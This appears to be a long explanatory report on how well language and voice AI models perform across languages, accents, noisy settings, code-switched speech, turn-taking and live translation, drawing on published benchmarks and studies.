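These scores probably overstate how well an assistant would do when it has to answer quickly. The models could "think", or write out their working, before answering. With thinking switched off, Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points lower on the same exam. A kitchen speaker that has to reply within a second or two has little time to think first.

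Models don't always score highest in English. Anthropic also used MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% in Hindi, 91.7% in English and 87.0% in Malayalam. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro also scored higher in Hindi than in English. The Hindi questions may have been easier, but a company that assumed its model would score highest in English would have been wrong on this test.

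Newer models have smaller gaps. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, an undated page for developers, gives Global-MMLU results for 14 languages as a percentage of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 keeps 99.8% of its English score in Spanish, 99.4% in Hindi and 98.5% in Yoruba. The figures for Claude Haiku 5.5 are 98.1%, 96.6% and 87.0%. The choice of model matters much more to a Yoruba speaker than to a Spanish speaker. A company that demonstrates one model in English and serves another to Yoruba speakers in Lagos may lose accuracy from both the change of model and the change of language.

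Differences of a point or less in that table mean little, because Anthropic excluded questions that its safety filters blocked or that went unanswered, up to 1.7% of the total for each score. The table also omits Igbo and Chichewa, the two languages in which Sonnet 4.6 did worst. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script, but many people type Hindi in Latin letters.

An average over all the languages would hide most of this. In September 2026 Anthropic reported an average of 94.0% across the 42 languages for Claude Fable 5.1. A 20-point drop in Igbo alone would lower such an average by less than half a point.

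### Writing in the language is harder

Someone who asks a question in Yoruba usually wants the answer in Yoruba too, but a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model can write in the language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests this indirectly by having a model translate a text into other languages and back, so the model has to write each language and then understand what it wrote. On a quality score that falls with each translation error, leading open models got above 88 with high-resource languages. With low-resource languages they got below 50, which the study counts as unusable.

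The study checked whether models corrected their own errors, in Yoruba for example, when translating back, which would hide those errors. Models told to translate faithfully reproduced the awkward phrasing. The study's ranking of six models also nearly matched their ranking by users' votes on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers, though six is a small sample.

*Left Behind* (2026) compared 2,000 model responses across English and two low-resource languages, Kazakh and Mongolian, and found that models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in the low-resource languages. The only model designed for multilingual coverage did worst. It replied in a related but wrong language, which a multiple-choice test would not reveal.

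There is much less evidence than this for most languages. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. The ten best-resourced languages typically had tests in 14 task categories, while low-resource languages had tests in one to three. Instruction following made up about 1% of the testing in the group of languages with the least data. An assistant with a respectable exam score in Igbo may therefore still fail to move an appointment when someone asks in Igbo.

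### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

The gap between English and other languages has narrowed on the tests that researchers repeat. When MMLU-ProX, a harder relative of MMLU, came out in 2025, the best model it tested was Qwen2.5-72B, from 2024, which scored 70.3% in English and 40.1% in Swahili. Anthropic reports a more recent improvement across its Claude Sonnet models. On Global-MMLU in Yoruba, Sonnet 4.5 reached 79% of its English score, Sonnet 4.6 86% and Sonnet 5.5 94%.

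Anthropic's cap on Sonnet 4.5's thinking probably doesn't explain the model's low score, because it still wrote more working than Sonnet 4.6 on a sample of English questions. Some of the improvement could come from translated exam questions that leaked into the training data.

The raw gap between languages is also a poor measure of progress, because it can grow as models improve even when relative performance stays the same. Suppose two models each score 80% as well in Swahili as in English. The weaker one gets 20% of the questions right in English and 16% in Swahili, a gap of 4 points. The stronger one gets 90% right in English and 72% in Swahili, a gap of 18 points.

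To deal with this, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, asked each question ten times in a source language, usually English, and ten times in each of the other languages. This gives each question a success rate *s* in the source language and an average success rate *t* in the others. They fitted a straight line through zero, *t* = *m* × *s*, and used its slope *m* as their score. A slope of 1 means the model does as well in the other languages as in the source language. The best-fitting slope is the sum of *s* × *t* over all questions divided by the sum of *s*². For three questions with *s* = 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and *t* = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, it is 1.42 / 1.68, or about 0.85.

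The correction can reverse a conclusion. From the smallest to the largest version of Google's Gemma 3, the slope rose from 0.58 to 0.77, an improvement, although the raw gap on a short form of MMLU-ProX grew from 2.7 to 6.4 points, which would suggest a decline. The smallest model's gap was small mainly because it did badly in every language.

Across 20 models released between 2024 and 2026, Bajpai and colleagues found clear progress, and they consider two of their three benchmarks nearly solved as measures of transfer from English. The third, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, remains hard. The slope improved more slowly with model size than accuracy suggested, so a company shouldn't expect size alone to close the gap. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose models make up 13 of the 20, but their method is simple enough for outsiders to repeat.

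The slope needs to be read with the same caution as Rabanser and colleagues' robustness score, because a model that is equally weak in English and Swahili would get a perfect 1.

### A comprehension test that English did not win

Exams test knowledge and reasoning along with language. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tried to test language understanding by itself in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*. Each of their 40 items gives a short scenario and asks a yes-or-no question about it. For example, one scenario is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer is yes. The words are common and the names are unambiguous, so a reader only has to keep track of who did what to whom.

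Linguists who were native speakers adapted the English items into 11 other languages. Forty native speakers of each language took the test, 480 people in all, and each of three models took it 40 times per language. Everyone saw each item three times. The table gives estimated accuracy in per cent for nine of the twelve languages.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
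| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

According to the study's abstract, the models did worse than people in all twelve languages. In the detailed results, however, the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-4o in Spanish or DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. In Japanese, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as a coin toss on questions that people almost never got wrong.

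English ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, it was one of five languages with no significant differences between them. People did equally well in English and Spanish, so there is no sign that the Spanish items were easier, at least for humans.

This is a narrow counterexample to the idea that English is always a model's best language. Forty runs show how consistently a model handles the same 40 items, but they provide little evidence about other kinds of sentence. The models are also older than those in Anthropic's table, where all three models did better in English than their average for the high-resource group. English is still a sensible guess for the best language on a knowledge exam, but a tester who wants to know how far performance falls should measure several strong languages and compare the weak ones with the best of them.

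Moskvina and colleagues also measured stability, meaning whether a model's answers were all right or all wrong when it was given the same item three times. Grok-3 was more stable than people in nine languages, including some in which it was much less accurate. When a model is stable but inaccurate, repeating a question will often produce the same mistake.

### Causes inferred from patterns in the scores

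The most familiar explanation is that models are trained on much less text in some languages than in others. A model trained on little Igbo text has few examples of each grammatical construction and few statements of each fact to learn from. The order of the groups in Anthropic's table fits this explanation, as does the concentration of its worst results in African languages. But this correlation doesn't establish that scarce text causes the poor results, because languages with little text also tend to have fewer tests, poorer translations and less attention from developers.

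The amount of text available in a language doesn't explain all the results of the comprehension study. GPT-4o scored 92% in Catalan and 82% in English, though there is far less text in Catalan. All three models did worst in Japanese, which Anthropic classes as high-resource. Models may do well in Catalan because it resembles Spanish. On average, each standard deviation of vocabulary distance from Spanish cut GPT-4o's odds of a correct answer by about 45%, while distance from English slightly raised them. This finding is partly circular because the researchers chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing that the models did well in it.

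They also found that the number of speakers mattered more for languages written in non-Latin scripts than for those written in the Latin alphabet. But only five of the twelve languages use non-Latin scripts, and the number of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text exists online. Bengali, for example, has many more speakers than Dutch but much less online text.

#### Tokenisation

Script matters partly because models process text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a program called a tokeniser. A common kind of tokeniser starts with the bytes in which a computer stores the text, then repeatedly joins the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample. Frequent English words soon become single tokens, while words in a script that is rare in the sample can remain split into several.

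The sentence "The meeting is on Friday." takes up 25 bytes. Its Hindi equivalent, "बैठक शुक्रवार को है।", takes up 54 because each letter, vowel sign and full stop in the Hindi script needs three bytes. A tokeniser with a token for every word and full stop would need six tokens for the English sentence and five for the Hindi. One that had learned no Hindi byte combinations would need 54 for the Hindi.

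Real tokenisers fall somewhere in between. Suppose one uses 15 tokens for the Hindi sentence and six for the English.

- A developer who pays by the token pays 2.5 times as much for Hindi.
- A model that can consider 120,000 tokens at once has room for 20,000 such sentences in English and 8,000 in Hindi, so it loses track of a long Hindi conversation sooner.
- A model that writes one token at a time takes 2.5 times as long to say the sentence in Hindi, which a person waiting for a voice assistant would notice.

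These costs follow directly from the token counts, but it is much less certain that fragmentation also makes answers less accurate. Moskvina and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for their results. They cite a study by Kim and colleagues of how well models find information in long texts in 26 languages. When that study compared texts with equal amounts of information instead of equal numbers of tokens, English fell further behind and the Slavic languages overtook the Romance ones, so a ranking of languages can depend on what the tester holds constant.

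#### Working through English

Many models seem to do part of their processing in something close to English, whatever language the user writes in. On this account, a model's early layers turn a Hindi question into an internal representation, the middle layers work out an answer, and the last layers put that answer into Hindi. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite several studies, including Wendler and colleagues (2024), that found these internal representations to be closer to English than to the language of the question.

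Finding English-like representations inside a model doesn't show that they cause its errors. They could cause some. The Hindi word *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", so a model that settled on one English meaning too early might look for an appointment on the wrong day. But they might also help, by letting a model that is weak in Kazakh use what it learned in English.

The comprehension results also fit badly with a simple version of the theory, in which everything goes through English. If that were true, English should have come first and languages similar to it should have done well, but neither happened. A better test would interfere with the English-like step and see whether answers in other languages improved or got worse.

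### Causes that researchers have tested by experiment

Several experiments suggest that a model often can't use in Persian what it learned in English. If it could, the imbalance in training text between languages would matter much less.

The ECLeKTic benchmark tests how well models transfer knowledge across twelve languages. Its questions come from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and translations of those questions test the transfer, according to *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025). Bajpai and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered a question correctly in the original language, it answered the translation correctly 61% of the time.

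Luck accounts for part of the missing 39%. A model that gets a question right half the time in both languages will fail half the translations of questions it first answered correctly, even though it does equally well in each language. On the slope measure, which allows for this, the model scored about 0.82. The result is also hard to interpret because a fact missing from the Persian Wikipedia may appear on another Persian website, and outsiders can't check what a commercial model was trained on.

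*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids that difficulty by controlling the training text. In the experiment, a model trained on English was trained further on Persian text stripped of anything about the people or things in the test questions. Any success in Persian above the level of guessing should then come from English. When the model had answered a question correctly in English, it was right in Persian 39.9% of the time, compared with 26.0% for guessing. If it guessed at that rate whenever it couldn't retrieve a fact, it retrieved only about 19% of those facts. The true share may be somewhat higher, since some of its correct English answers will have been lucky guesses.

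The model's accuracy on facts it did not know in English was 24.4%, about what guessing would give, which makes it less likely that some questions were just easy to guess in Persian.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) shows that language models can fail to carry knowledge from one language to another even without differences in grammar or culture. The study trained models on invented facts, which they could not have encountered elsewhere, and measured how much of what they learned in one language was available in another, on a scale where 0% means nothing carried over and 100% means practically everything did. Between English and Arabic, the result was 0.9%. As a control, the study used two versions of English with separate vocabularies, so that the model started with no information linking a word in one version to the same word in the other. The result was −2.6%,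 which is effectively zero.

When the researchers partly tied the numerical representations of matching words, knowledge began to transfer between the two "languages". The score was 8.6% at a tying level of 20%, 82.7% at 50%, and 95.8% at 90%. A second set of invented facts gave noisier results with the same pattern. In this experiment, a lack of shared representations was enough to prevent transfer even though both "languages" were English.

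Real languages are rarely so separate. English and Spanish share an alphabet, many names and many word fragments, whereas English and Arabic share much less. This could be one reason script matters so much in other studies, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains the scores of large commercial models. The best remedy in the study raised the English–Arabic result to only 12.6%.

Sometimes a model has learned a fact but fails to produce it. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) had models approach a question through other languages before answering, which improved knowledge transfer on ECLeKTic by up to 21%. The method also helped with facts that appear in Wikipedia in every language tested. A wrong answer in Korean is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned the fact in Korean. A developer may be able to recover some of these facts without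 retraining, though answers would take longer.

#### Training after the first stage

Developers first train a model to continue text, then train it further on examples and feedback so that it follows instructions. This second stage, called post-training, relies mostly on high-resource languages because there is little suitable material in others. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measured the effect of post-training by comparing models before and after it. The test, which covers 101 languages, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checks whether the model gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

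Post-training reduced this grammatical ability, and the decline was substantially larger in low-resource languages. Because the comparison is between earlier and later versions of the same models, it is good evidence that something in post-training caused the decline. It doesn't prove that the shortage of other languages in the post-training data is responsible. Testing that would require post-training copies of one model on different mixtures of languages and comparing them.

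The language of the instructions also affects what a test can detect. When models in the study were asked directly about a sentence's grammar, they did better than chance only in high-resource languages. Translating the instructions into the language being tested helped most in low-resource languages, where it revealed grammatical knowledge that the probability test had barely detected. A tester who writes the instructions in English and changes only the test sentences may therefore underestimate a model's Yoruba.

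## How do accents, noise and live conversation affect voice assistants and translators?

Written tests of a language model leave out the speaker's voice, the room and the back-and-forth of conversation, any of which can make the model fail a request it would have handled in writing. A recent British test of both accent and noise found that noise and competing voices harmed performance far more than accent did. Speech recognisers make many more errors when African speakers mix English into their own languages. A model that replies almost instantly may also interrupt whenever the user pauses.

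### From the wake word to the spoken reply

Most assistants start when a small program on the device detects a wake word, a phrase such as "Hey Meta". The assistant doesn't start if the program misses the phrase, and it can start by accident when the program mistakes something on television for it. The microphones also pick up other sounds in the room along with the request. Devices with several microphones use beamforming, which combines their signals to make sound from one direction, usually the user's mouth, louder than the rest. The assistant then has to complete the steps described earlier, from transcription to the spoken reply, before the user gives up.

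In a chain of separate systems, the language model usually receives only the transcript, so it can't recover a shop's name that the speech recogniser dropped or tell a firm "yes" from a hesitant one. A model that takes in audio directly could in principle do both, but some of these models still respond mainly to the words and make little use of tone, according to *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from the voice AI company Hume AI. An advantage of the chain is that engineers can check the transcript to see whether the recogniser or the language model made a mistake.

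### One wrong word

The standard measure of speech recognition is word error rate, which compares the transcript with what the person said:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, *D* the number it dropped, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words the person spoke.

Suppose a customer asks a banking assistant, "How much have I spent in the last sixty days?" If the recogniser writes "sixteen" for "sixty", one of the ten words is wrong, so the word error rate is 10%, and the assistant adds up spending for the wrong period. If the recogniser instead adds "um" at the start and drops "have", the rate is 20%, but the assistant can still answer correctly.

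Speech recognisers make the first mistake. *Mind the Accent Gap* (Haq, Rudovic and colleagues, 2026), a study by the British bank NatWest, found that recognisers repeatedly confused "60" with "sixteen" or "six". The customer then gets a confident answer about the wrong number of days. When a recogniser turned a question about spending at Tesco into "Hi Monte Santesco last year", the assistant did nothing, which at least lets the customer know to try again.

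Word error rate is still a useful guide, because the systems with lower rates in NatWest's tests generally produced more correct tool calls. But one system got 67% of its tool calls right in a condition where its word error rate was 49.8%, because most of its errors were in filler words and it got the important financial words right.

### Accents and dialects

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, according to the passage quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI incidents. The researchers attributed the gap to the part of the systems that interprets sounds, because differences in vocabulary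 or grammar could not explain it when the words were the same.

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap. Across four commercial systems, error rates averaged 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Chicano speakers. IBM's system, however, had an error rate of 21% for both African American and white speakers. The study had only four speakers in each group, all reading listed words in a fixed phrase.

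Conversations between nurses and patients at home produced much higher rates. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) found medians of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients with an Amazon transcription service, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. The recordings in the three studies differ too much for the results to show a trend. The results are also weak evidence about the recognisers of 2026, since Scott and colleagues ran their tests in 2022 and the home-care study dates from 2024.

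The NatWest study used recent systems but compared accents within Britain. Ninety people recorded banking questions in a quiet place, and the researchers made noisy and otherwise degraded versions of each recording. The table shows word error rates in per cent for five of the eleven set-ups, averaged over all conditions.

| System | Non-British | Other British | Scottish | Southern English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
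| Qwen3-ASR, whole recording | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-ASR, one-second pieces | 12.8 | 13.3 | 22.2 | 12.9 |
| Cohere | 14.5 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 15.8 |
| Whisper Turbo | 14.9 | 17.8 | 16.1 | 18.2 |
| Nemotron, before extra training | 18.1 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 17.4 |

Haq and colleagues found lower error rates for Scottish speakers than for Southern English speakers in eight of eleven set-ups, although they had started from the premise that recognisers struggle with Scottish and other regional accents. The main exception was Qwen3-ASR, whose Scottish error rate nearly doubled when it received the audio in one-second pieces, as a live assistant might, instead of all at once. A company that tested only finished recordings would have missed this increase.

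Each accent group had only 20 to 26 speakers, and "Other British" combined Welsh, Northern Irish and Yorkshire voices, so the study can't rule out problems with any one of those accents. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), by contrast, finds substantial performance gaps between standard and accented English. It uses ten hours of speech in each of six English accents (Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Filipino, Scottish and Singaporean), newly collected to reduce the chance that the systems had trained on it.

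A dialect differs from the standard language in words and grammar as well as sound, so a language model may make errors even with a perfect transcript. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, measured robustness by dividing each model's score on Japanese dialects by its score on standard Japanese. Speech models tended to be robust when the text models they were built on were robust. Training on dialect data and further training the component that encodes sound both helped, which suggests that both the language and the sound cause errors.

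### Two languages in one sentence

Many bilingual people switch languages in mid-sentence, which linguists call code-switching. How well recognisers cope depends heavily on which test one believes.

Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CoSE-E*, tested eight systems on 1,212 office requests that mixed English with Spanish, French, Canadian French, German or Mandarin. The best recogniser, Scribe from ElevenLabs, had word error rates of about 2% to 4% in the European languages and 7% in Mandarin. Whisper's rate reached 149% in Mandarin because it was translating the mixed speech instead of transcribing it. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

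All of that audio was synthetic, using ten voices made with ElevenLabs' own speech generator, which may have given the company's recogniser an advantage.

For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of natural speech from YouTube videos and podcasts in 16 languages and varieties, most of them African, and tested five systems on 12 of the 16. The average word error rate was 56.5% for ElevenLabs' recogniser and 55.1% for Google's Gemini 3.6. The best system, Sahara V2.5, averaged 35.9%, with an error rate of at least 24% in every language. These rates are probably slightly lower than they would otherwise have been, because the researchers told every system the main language of each recording.

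Synthetic voices don't account for the whole difference between the two tests. The tests also use different languages, and companies have far more Spanish than Igbo to train on. *AfriSwitch* also counts a missing tone mark as an error. In Yoruba, *igba* can mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg" depending on its marks, but a language model could often infer the right meaning from the rest of the sentence.

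Sahara appears to be a product of Intron Health, where the researchers work, so its first-place result needs an independent check. But the previous version came last, with 59.9%, and such a large improvement within one product suggests that targeted training works well for these languages.

A low average error rate can also hide a failure to recognise one language. Okocha and Grant (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested 11 systems on 2,000 utterances that mixed English and Yoruba. Almost all the systems had an error rate above 97% on the Yoruba words but recognised the English words far better. If someone says eight English words and two Yoruba ones, a recogniser that gets only the English right has a word error rate of 20%, but it can't place a call if the two words it missed are the name of the person to call.

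Models that take audio directly also have trouble with speech that mixes languages. *CS3-Bench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on the same factual questions, spoken by synthetic voices in English and in Mandarin with English names and terms. Accuracy fell from 80% to 53% for Kimi-Audio, the best on the mixed questions, and from 77% to 26% for VocalNet-ML, the worst. The researchers chose questions that are hard to phrase without English, so there was no Mandarin-only version, and some of the drop may come from Mandarin rather than the mixing. Further training, which included synthetic mixed-language conversations, raised VocalNet-ML to 46%.

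An assistant can answer correctly but still be hard to understand. In the same test, Kimi-Audio gave the most correct answers to the mixed questions but pronounced English words worst, and the speech recogniser Whisper could identify only 54% of the English words in its replies. Whisper is itself unreliable on mixed speech, so a bilingual listener would probably have understood more.

### Noise, and speech recorded on glasses

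In NatWest's tests, adding noise to the recordings affected errors much more than customers' accents did. The average word error rate rose from 6.0% in the clean recordings to 9.8% with room echo, 11.8% with background noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line and 20.0% with competing voices. It reached 28.6% when the researchers simulated a poor device, compressed sound and a quieter voice together. The difference between the best and worst accent groups was at most 3.3 percentage points in ten of the eleven set-ups.

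Even in clean audio, 22% of the tool calls were wrong, most often in the time period the customer had asked about. Speech recognition may not have caused all of these errors. The tool calls treated as correct came from a majority vote of ten language model runs on the written questions, with a manual check. A model that gives varying answers to the same text would sometimes differ from that vote even with perfect speech recognition.

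*WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, used real noise instead. Its 3,842 recordings were made on smart glasses in places such as offices, cafés, cars, parks and streets. Except in the translation task, the speakers were native English speakers who loosely followed a script. The other tasks were answering questions, calling tools such as a calendar, and staying silent when the wearer was talking to somebody else. The table shows percentage accuracy on these tasks in some of the settings.

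| Sound | Recordings | GPT-4o Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Whisper with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet office | 624 | 52 | 68 | 77 | 63 |
| Vehicles | 402 | 40 | 63 | 74 | 62 |
| Construction | 358 | 37 | 47 | 74 | 52 |
| Music | 106 | 37 | 71 | 67 | 47 |
| Wind | 42 | 36 | 29 | 41 | 57 |

Construction noise lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 21 points compared with a quiet office, but by only 3 points when the model reasoned before answering. Wind was worse for both versions, though with 42 recordings those figures could easily be off by 15 points. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

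The difference in scores between quiet and noisy places may partly reflect the tasks recorded in each. Lin and colleagues suggest, when explaining another result, that the question-answering recordings came mostly from quiet indoor places. If so, a model that is good at questions and poor at tool calls would score worse in noisy places even if it recognized every word. GPT-4o Audio scored 59% on general knowledge questions and 9% on tool calls, often because it answered in prose when it should have called a tool. Kimi-Audio scored 32% on the questions and 63% on tool calls, and it did much better outdoors. The researchers attribute this to its noisy training data, but the mixture of tasks could have produced the same result.

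Adding noise to quiet recordings avoids this problem, because each system gets the same sentence with and without the noise. But it doesn't capture how people speak louder and change their pronunciation in loud places, or the sound of wind hitting the microphone. NatWest's figures are therefore good evidence about which systems tolerate noise better, but weaker evidence about how many words any of them would miss in a real pub.

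Synthetic voices make it easier to test many languages and tasks. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used them to generate more than 6,000 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. Every model tested struggled with tasks that needed several tools in sequence. A fault that appears even with clean synthetic speech is probably real, but a good score is less informative because synthetic speech doesn't include mumbling, restarted sentences or speakers turning away from the microphone unless someone adds them.

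*WearVox* also compared a model that received only the beamformed sound with one that also received the signal from a second channel. The second channel raised accuracy at ignoring side conversations from 85% to 94% and at calling tools from 59% to 64%, but made no real difference to answering questions.

Results for chains and direct-audio models were mixed here, as in the noise experiments described earlier. The chain of Whisper and GPT-5 was the best of the existing systems at answering questions. It was worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash at calling tools and at recognising when the wearer was speaking to someone else, which is harder to judge from a transcript. The two designs also used different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

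### Pauses, interruptions and delay

A simple assistant waits for a fixed period of silence before it answers. A half-second limit cuts off anyone who pauses for longer, while a limit of a second and a half delays every reply by that much.

Full-duplex models listen while they speak, so they can decide continuously whether to talk. Full-Duplex-Bench, a family of tests, measures how well they do this. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), the first version checks whether a model stays quiet when the user merely pauses, replies when the user has finished, gives way to interruptions, and shows it is listening with sounds such as "mm-hm" at suitable moments. A run includes 353 pauses, 216 from recorded speech and 137 from synthetic speech. A later version adds background speech and people talking to a third party, and measures how quickly the model stops and responds.

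*D2* (2026) shows why one of these scores alone can mislead. Its full-duplex version of the Qwen3-Omni model took its turn in at least 99% of cases, with an average delay of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, and handled 99.5% of interruptions. But it stayed silent in only 19% to 26% of the pauses in synthetic speech, so it would often interrupt hesitant users. BayLing-Duplex, also in the comparison, stayed silent in 72% of the pauses but took an average of 5.6 seconds to reply. A demonstration with a rehearsed presenter would favour the first model, because the presenter would rarely pause before finishing a thought.

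Chains can also be quick. *HiThink Turn* (2026) added a turn-management component to a chain and measured an average end-to-end delay of 0.6 seconds. Letting that component react to signs of interruption, instead of waiting until a full response was clearly needed, raised its success rate with interruptions from 89% to 98%.

Voice systems have more trouble handling interruptions when they are frequent or when there is noise. *FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) tested three open systems on more than 40 hours of generated speech with 1,200 interruptions, and all three sometimes failed to respond to the user in those conditions.

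A model can also stop at the right moment and then ignore what the user said. If someone interrupts with "no, Thursday", an assistant that falls silent, answers promptly and books Friday gets full marks on a timing test. *EchoChain* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for this and checks whether the reply uses the new information. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) uses longer conversations with an automated examiner, which scores how the model handles corrections. *EchoChain* objects that the examiner adapts to each model, so two models may not face the same interruptions.

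Scores from different tests are hard to compare. According to *TurnBench* (2026), which checks 14 systems against human-labelled events, each existing benchmark defines an interruption differently.

Even a model that detects perfectly when to speak needs time to work out its answer. In *WearVox*, Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 1.6 seconds to begin responding, or 5.5 seconds with thinking turned on. Thinking raised its accuracy on tool calls from 44% to 68% and added less than a second of delay, which most people would accept. On questions that came with search results, thinking increased the delay from 1.5 to 9.2 seconds and left accuracy at 49%. A company could reasonably turn thinking on for some requests and off for others.

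### Live translation

A live translator can wait for the whole sentence before it starts, but then the listener falls behind. If it starts earlier, it may have to predict the rest, and how often it must do so depends on the word order of the two languages.

The German sentence *Ich sage den Termin am Freitag ab* means "I am cancelling the appointment on Friday". If the last word were *zu* instead of *ab*, the speaker would be accepting the appointment. The main verb is the third word of the English sentence, but a listener can't be sure which verb the German speaker means until the seventh word.

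A translator that starts after two German words and then produces one English word for each further German word has to choose between "cancelling" and "accepting" after hearing only *Ich sage den Termin*. To hear the *ab* that signals cancelling before it chooses, it would have to start after five words, which at two and a half words a second means waiting 2 seconds instead of 0.8. The Spanish *Cancelo la cita del viernes* puts the verb first, so an early start is much safer. Persian and Hindi usually put the verb last, which made them awkward languages for Google's interrupted demo at I/O, but a late verb would more likely cause a delay or a wrong guess than a complete stop.

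Spoken output is also harder to correct than captions. Captions on a lens can change when the last word arrives, but by then a listener has already heard the word "accepting" and may act on it.

Meta's glasses offer both forms. According to Jaloza's Meta article *Speaking Our Languages*, live translation began as a demo feature for the company's then-unannounced glasses with a display, before Meta added it to its existing Ray-Ban glasses. The software runs as a chain of steps on the glasses, so it works without a connection. Meta says it has cut the delay from more than 5 seconds to 2.7 by translating every few words instead of waiting for a complete phrase.

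That design makes the German problem hard to avoid, and German is one of the six languages. An engineering manager concedes in the article that "the accuracy isn't perfect", but Meta gives no error rate and doesn't say which languages the 2.7 seconds applies to, or whether it is measured from the speaker's first word or last. In *AI glasses for students and travelers*, Meta promises that users can "converse with locals in other languages", again without an accuracy figure. The article says quality is difficult to track partly because everything happens on the glasses, so Meta's engineers receive fewer logs than they would like. Each new language also needs its own training and evaluation for each device, so good results on one model of glasses may not carry over to another.

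*WearVox* tests translation on 1,000 recorded conversations that pair English with Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, German or French. Meta helped make the benchmark, but it doesn't test the product Meta sells. A language model scored each translation and gave zero for any turn attributed to the wrong speaker. GPT-4o Audio scored 76%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50%, or 70% with thinking. A chain of Whisper and GPT-5 reached 93%, but the researchers had supplied where each turn began and who was speaking, which glasses used in a café would have to detect.

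All the models received the whole conversation before translating any of it, so they never had to choose a verb early. The researchers assume that scores in this setting closely track scores in live translation. That may hold for a language that puts the verb early, but it needs testing for German. A useful test of the glasses would report both accuracy and delay for the same conversations, because a manufacturer can improve either one by making the other worse.

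## Can translated benchmarks show that a model works in another language?

A translated benchmark can show whether a model keeps its general knowledge when the questions are in another language. It is much weaker evidence that the model knows about the places where people speak that language, or understands how they would phrase a request. Anthropic's widest comparison of languages still relies on such a test, *Global MMLU*. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) made it by running an English exam through Google Translate and having people correct part of the result. They left 16 languages as machine translation, including Igbo, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 16 points lower than in English.

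### How much of the testing is translated

Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 benchmarks, containing 242 datasets in 219 languages, to measure how common translation is. Claude Opus 4.6 read the paper behind each benchmark and recorded each dataset's languages, whether its content was translated, whether native speakers had annotated it and whether it reflected local culture. For each judgement, the model gave a confidence rating and quoted a supporting passage. People then checked the entries against the papers and made the final decisions, and uncertain entries were marked for compulsory review. The quoted passages make false entries fairly easy to spot, but a reviewer could still miss something the model had overlooked.

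The audit counts a dataset once for each language it covers, so a dataset in 20 languages counts 20 times. By this count, 56% are translations from English, 36% are original writing in the language and 8% are partial adaptations. Counting each dataset only once gives a smaller share of translations, with 85 of the 242 datasets translated from English and 128 original. The shares differ because the translated datasets cover more languages on average.

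The languages with the least data depend most on translation. Only about 20% of their pairs are native, compared with about 40% for the best-resourced languages, and translation software tends to be worst in languages where it has had little text to learn from. Low-resource languages are also tested on far fewer kinds of task. Only about 25 pairs in the whole audit test safety, and almost all of those are in better-resourced languages. Just 8 of the 51 benchmarks report their annotators' demographics, such as origin or education, so readers usually can't tell what kinds of people decided the right answers.

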